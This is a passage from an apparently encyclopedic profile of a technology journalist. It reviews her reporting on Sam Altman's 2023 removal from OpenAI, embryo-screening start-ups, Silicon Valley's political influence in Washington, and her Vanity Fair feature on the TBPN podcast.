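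The Information also published her articles on Humane, a start-up with a wearable AI device, and on Meredith Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, in the second half of 2023. In 2024 she wrote about Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder it had hired to run its consumer AI products, and about other countries' plans to resist American dominance in AI, according to The Information. (The archive also includes short news items without a byline, which may not be hers.)

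### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

The biggest story of Black's first year there was Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, seven months after she had profiled him for Insider. Altman helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 (Fortune, *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters*, 2023). OpenAI later added a for-profit company, which raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board kept absolute control of both, according to The Ringer (2023). The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

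On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman over Google Meet and said in a press release that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, so outsiders came up with their own theories. Over the next few days, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him stayed on the new board.

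Black and her colleague Paris Martineau covered the crisis in a long feature for The Information, "From King to Exile to King Again". The summary under the headline calls the crisis "120 hours of self-inflicted chaos", which places the blame within OpenAI but not specifically on Altman or the board.

The feature opens on the Thursday afternoon before the dismissal, when Altman appeared with rivals from Google and Meta at a business summit in San Francisco. Laurene Powell Jobs, the moderator, asked whether the rapid development of AI could lead to "human catastrophe". Altman brushed this off and said some of the critics' safety concerns were misguided. He said the industry would eventually need stricter safeguards, but the current models were "fine" and did not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations".

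Six months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions are compatible if he wanted licences only for models much more powerful than any that existed. Still, someone who heard only his summit remarks would not have guessed that he wanted a regulator.

Martineau and Black also point out that Apple's board once forced out Powell Jobs's late husband, Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who later returned and led the company to greater success. The comparison flatters Altman. Jobs was away for more than a decade, and people think the board was wrong partly because of what he did after he returned. In November 2023, nobody could know how Altman's return would turn out.

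Many commentators at the time blamed effective altruism (EA) for the dismissal. Two of the directors who voted for the dismissal had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations. The free part of Martineau and Black's article does not mention EA.

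There are good reasons to doubt that EA was the main cause. Toner and McCauley held only two of the board's six seats, and Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held two others. Removing Altman also required the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora.

Later accounts also put more weight on Altman's conduct. Bajekal and Perrigo, who profiled him for TIME, spoke to two people familiar with the board's proceedings, who said Altman had been told more than once that he sometimes pretended to agree with people. The sources saw this as part of an attempt to consolidate power, though one added that he was "not an evil genius" and cared about OpenAI's mission. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances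 inside the company.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

The board's loss of trust in Altman does not rule out some influence from EA. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to insist that the chief executive be honest with the board. But the problem was still Altman's candour, and EA would only be a reason to take it seriously.

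Altman partly agreed with Black when she interviewed him that spring. If he tends to make people feel he agrees with them, as the TIME account suggests, his agreement with a critical reporter is weak evidence of what he thinks.

### Fertility companies and the technology right

In the summer of 2024 Black returned to the technologies that pronatalists had been counting on. In *Dawn of the Silicon Valley Superbaby*, she and MacColl described a boom in start-ups working on embryo testing, sperm freezing and even artificial wombs. They named Altman, Peter Thiel and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among the billionaire backers.

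One company in the article is Orchid, a San Francisco start-up founded by Noor Siddiqui. An extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic modification, describes a customer who carries a rare BRCA-1 mutation. His mother and aunt had died young of ovarian cancer linked to the mutation, and he wanted to test his and his partner's embryos before choosing which to implant. Orchid charged $2,500 an embryo. Its investors included Armstrong, Dylan Field of the design software company Figma, and Anne Wojcicki of 23andMe.

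This customer had a much stronger case for testing embryos than the Collinses, who selected theirs for traits such as intelligence. Each embryo has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a parent's BRCA-1 mutation, and a test can look for it directly. Testing five embryos would cost him and his wife $12,500 and give them about a 97% chance of finding at least one without the mutation.

Orchid also sells estimates for conditions such as diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, which depend on many genes and on how people live, so a test can only change the odds that a child will develop them. Choosing between embryos is also harder, because the one with the lowest risk of diabetes may have a higher risk of another condition.

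A year later, The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* covered the same company and credited The Information with first reporting a detail about one of the company's clients. The Post described customers comparing embryos by spreadsheet, perhaps weighing 1.7 times the usual risk of heart disease against a score of 2.7 for schizophrenia. Such numbers are easy to misread because heart disease is far more common than schizophrenia, and a smaller relative increase in its risk can mean many more people falling ill.

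Black was also writing more about politics. Her archive at The Information lists two articles from late 2023 about All-In, a podcast by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, later became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to the archive, her subjects in the second half of 2024 included a far-right "guru" with friends in Silicon Valley, women in technology who were "sounding an alarm", the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the media's failure to notice the rise of a new technology right.

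"The Antichrist and the New Apostles", listed by The Information, came out around the end of that year. It is probably the story Black later described as being about Christianity in technology, with a "somewhat critical eye" on some people in Thiel's circle. Two podcasters who were friends with some of those people spent 40 minutes criticizing it. One of them, Jordi Hays, said Black lacked the "literary chops and expertise" to write something groundbreaking.

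Hays then called Black to make peace, and told her that their public rivalry was like professional wrestling and that she could take offence or use it to attract readers. Black later wrote that traffic from the podcast had helped make the story one of her best performing that year.

Thiel has since explicitly connected his religious ideas to AI. In a talk quoted in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. If a powerful investor sees Yudkowsky's call to halt AI research as literally or figuratively satanic, his theology matters to the debate about AI safety.

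### Washington in 2025

Black's new beat was technology policy and the administration of Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025. She had already written about recruitment for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the group led by Elon Musk that set out to cut federal spending and staff.

Most of the attention had gone to Musk and the young people from his companies who were searching the government for waste, but Black looked at the other technology people involved in the administration. For The Information, she compiled a chart of more than two dozen with formal or informal roles and found that at least four were current or former partners of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, was advising DOGE, and Scott Kupor was to run the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

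Black wrote that one could "practically call this the Andreessen Horowitz administration". By her own numbers, that is an exaggeration, since four people out of more than two dozen is at most 16%. But a firm can have influence without a majority, and the positions matter more than the number of people. Andreessen has argued that delaying AI will cause deaths, and he had an advisory role in a government that would decide how far to regulate it.

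Black also wrote an article listing new think tanks. According to a newsletter from The Information, she asked around Washington about which groups technology leaders should know. Many had backers from the industry, such as Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook.

That spring she also covered a protégé of Thiel's at the health department, lobbyists, and Collison's hopes for "abundance". According to The Information, she and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan wrote about the political ambitions of Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In June, after Black had left, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its AI work.

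The archive also shows how many comments subscribers left under each article. Articles about politics generally drew many more than those about AI companies. A feature on All-In drew 29 comments, the one on women in technology 24, the one on DOGE recruitment 23 and "The Antichrist and the New Apostles" 19. The article on Altman's dismissal drew four, and those on Scale AI and on other countries' AI plans drew three each. But the article on Humane drew 13, and the one on Ben Horowitz only three. Comments are a poor measure of readership, because people mostly comment when they want to argue.

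### Vanity Fair and the Technology Brothers

Black's first feature as a Vanity Fair correspondent was about the podcasters who had attacked her. Black (2026), in *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?*, profiled John Coogan and Jordi Hays, the hosts of TBPN, a daily live show about technology and business. It appeared in the Winter 2026 issue, and Roush (2026), in *The cult-like tech podcast that breaks news*, drew attention to it on 8 January. (Vanity Fair's 2026 profile of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is by Joe Hagan.)

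Black sat in on a recording in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025 and was still interviewing the hosts, Coogan and Hays, that November, so the reporting overlapped with her residency at Omidyar Network. The show runs for more than three hours a day. The hosts ring a gong when guests have raised money for their companies. Coogan co-founded Soylent, a name Black had used in 2023 to describe the kind of world she feared.

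The article is partly about how AI companies now reach the public. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its executives gave TBPN the kind of exclusive interviews that technology reporters had "spent years begging for". Black counted herself among them. Altman, Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg have all been on the show.

Coogan and Hays have invested in start-ups, text with much of Silicon Valley, and pause to advertise their sponsors. In Black's words, "the conflict of interest is a feature, not a bug". Their knowledge of the business is part of the appeal. They cover AI companies' competition for researchers like professional sport and assume their audience already knows the jargon.

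Black places the show among a group of "right-leaning techno-optimist outlets" made and funded by Silicon Valley, for and about Silicon Valley. She traces part of the strategy to a 2024 essay by the publicist Lulu Cheng Meservey, who told founders to speak for themselves on social media rather than let the media control their stories. Meservey also advised TBPN on its launch.

Hays reasonably argued that a show run by one venture capital firm would promote that firm's investments, whereas TBPN often puts competitors on the same episode and aims to be the "Switzerland of technology". Black agreed that TBPN was somewhat more objective than the firms' own media. But a show can be neutral between AI companies and still favour AI, because companies that disagree about whose model is best can all want the public to use AI more.

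By November the hosts were responding to complaints that they blindly supported technology. They told Black they were willing to question inflated valuations, and they had begun to talk more about psychosis brought on by chatbots, jobs lost to AI, and the industry's enthusiasm for adult content and gambling. When Hays started to say that, as fathers, they cared about more than the next 12 months of data centre construction, Coogan interrupted to say they cared about the next 12 *years* of it. Hays said he had meant what education would be like by then, similar to what Black had asked Altman about the mother of three.

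The hosts' audience is small but extremely rich. "You can just count the billionaires that follow the show," Hays told Black. This gives TBPN's conversations about AI an unusual route to influence. Coogan said that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed his revised forecast of when AGI would arrive on the show, it was "narrative-setting in venture" and should have moved the markets. The logic is that the value of a company such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, depends heavily on expectations of how much AI there will be, so investors who change their forecasts may also change what they fund.

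Black disclosed that she was writing about competitors who had insulted her work. She was fair to them and gave them plenty of room to explain themselves. The article's weakness is that she does not examine the interviews that made the show important. She never reports what OpenAI's executives said about GPT-5 or which questions the hosts failed to ask, so readers cannot judge what the public lost when OpenAI chose a friendlier interviewer. The only outsider she quotes from an interview about the show is Andrew Ross Sorkin, a New York Times columnist and CNBC host, who admires it.
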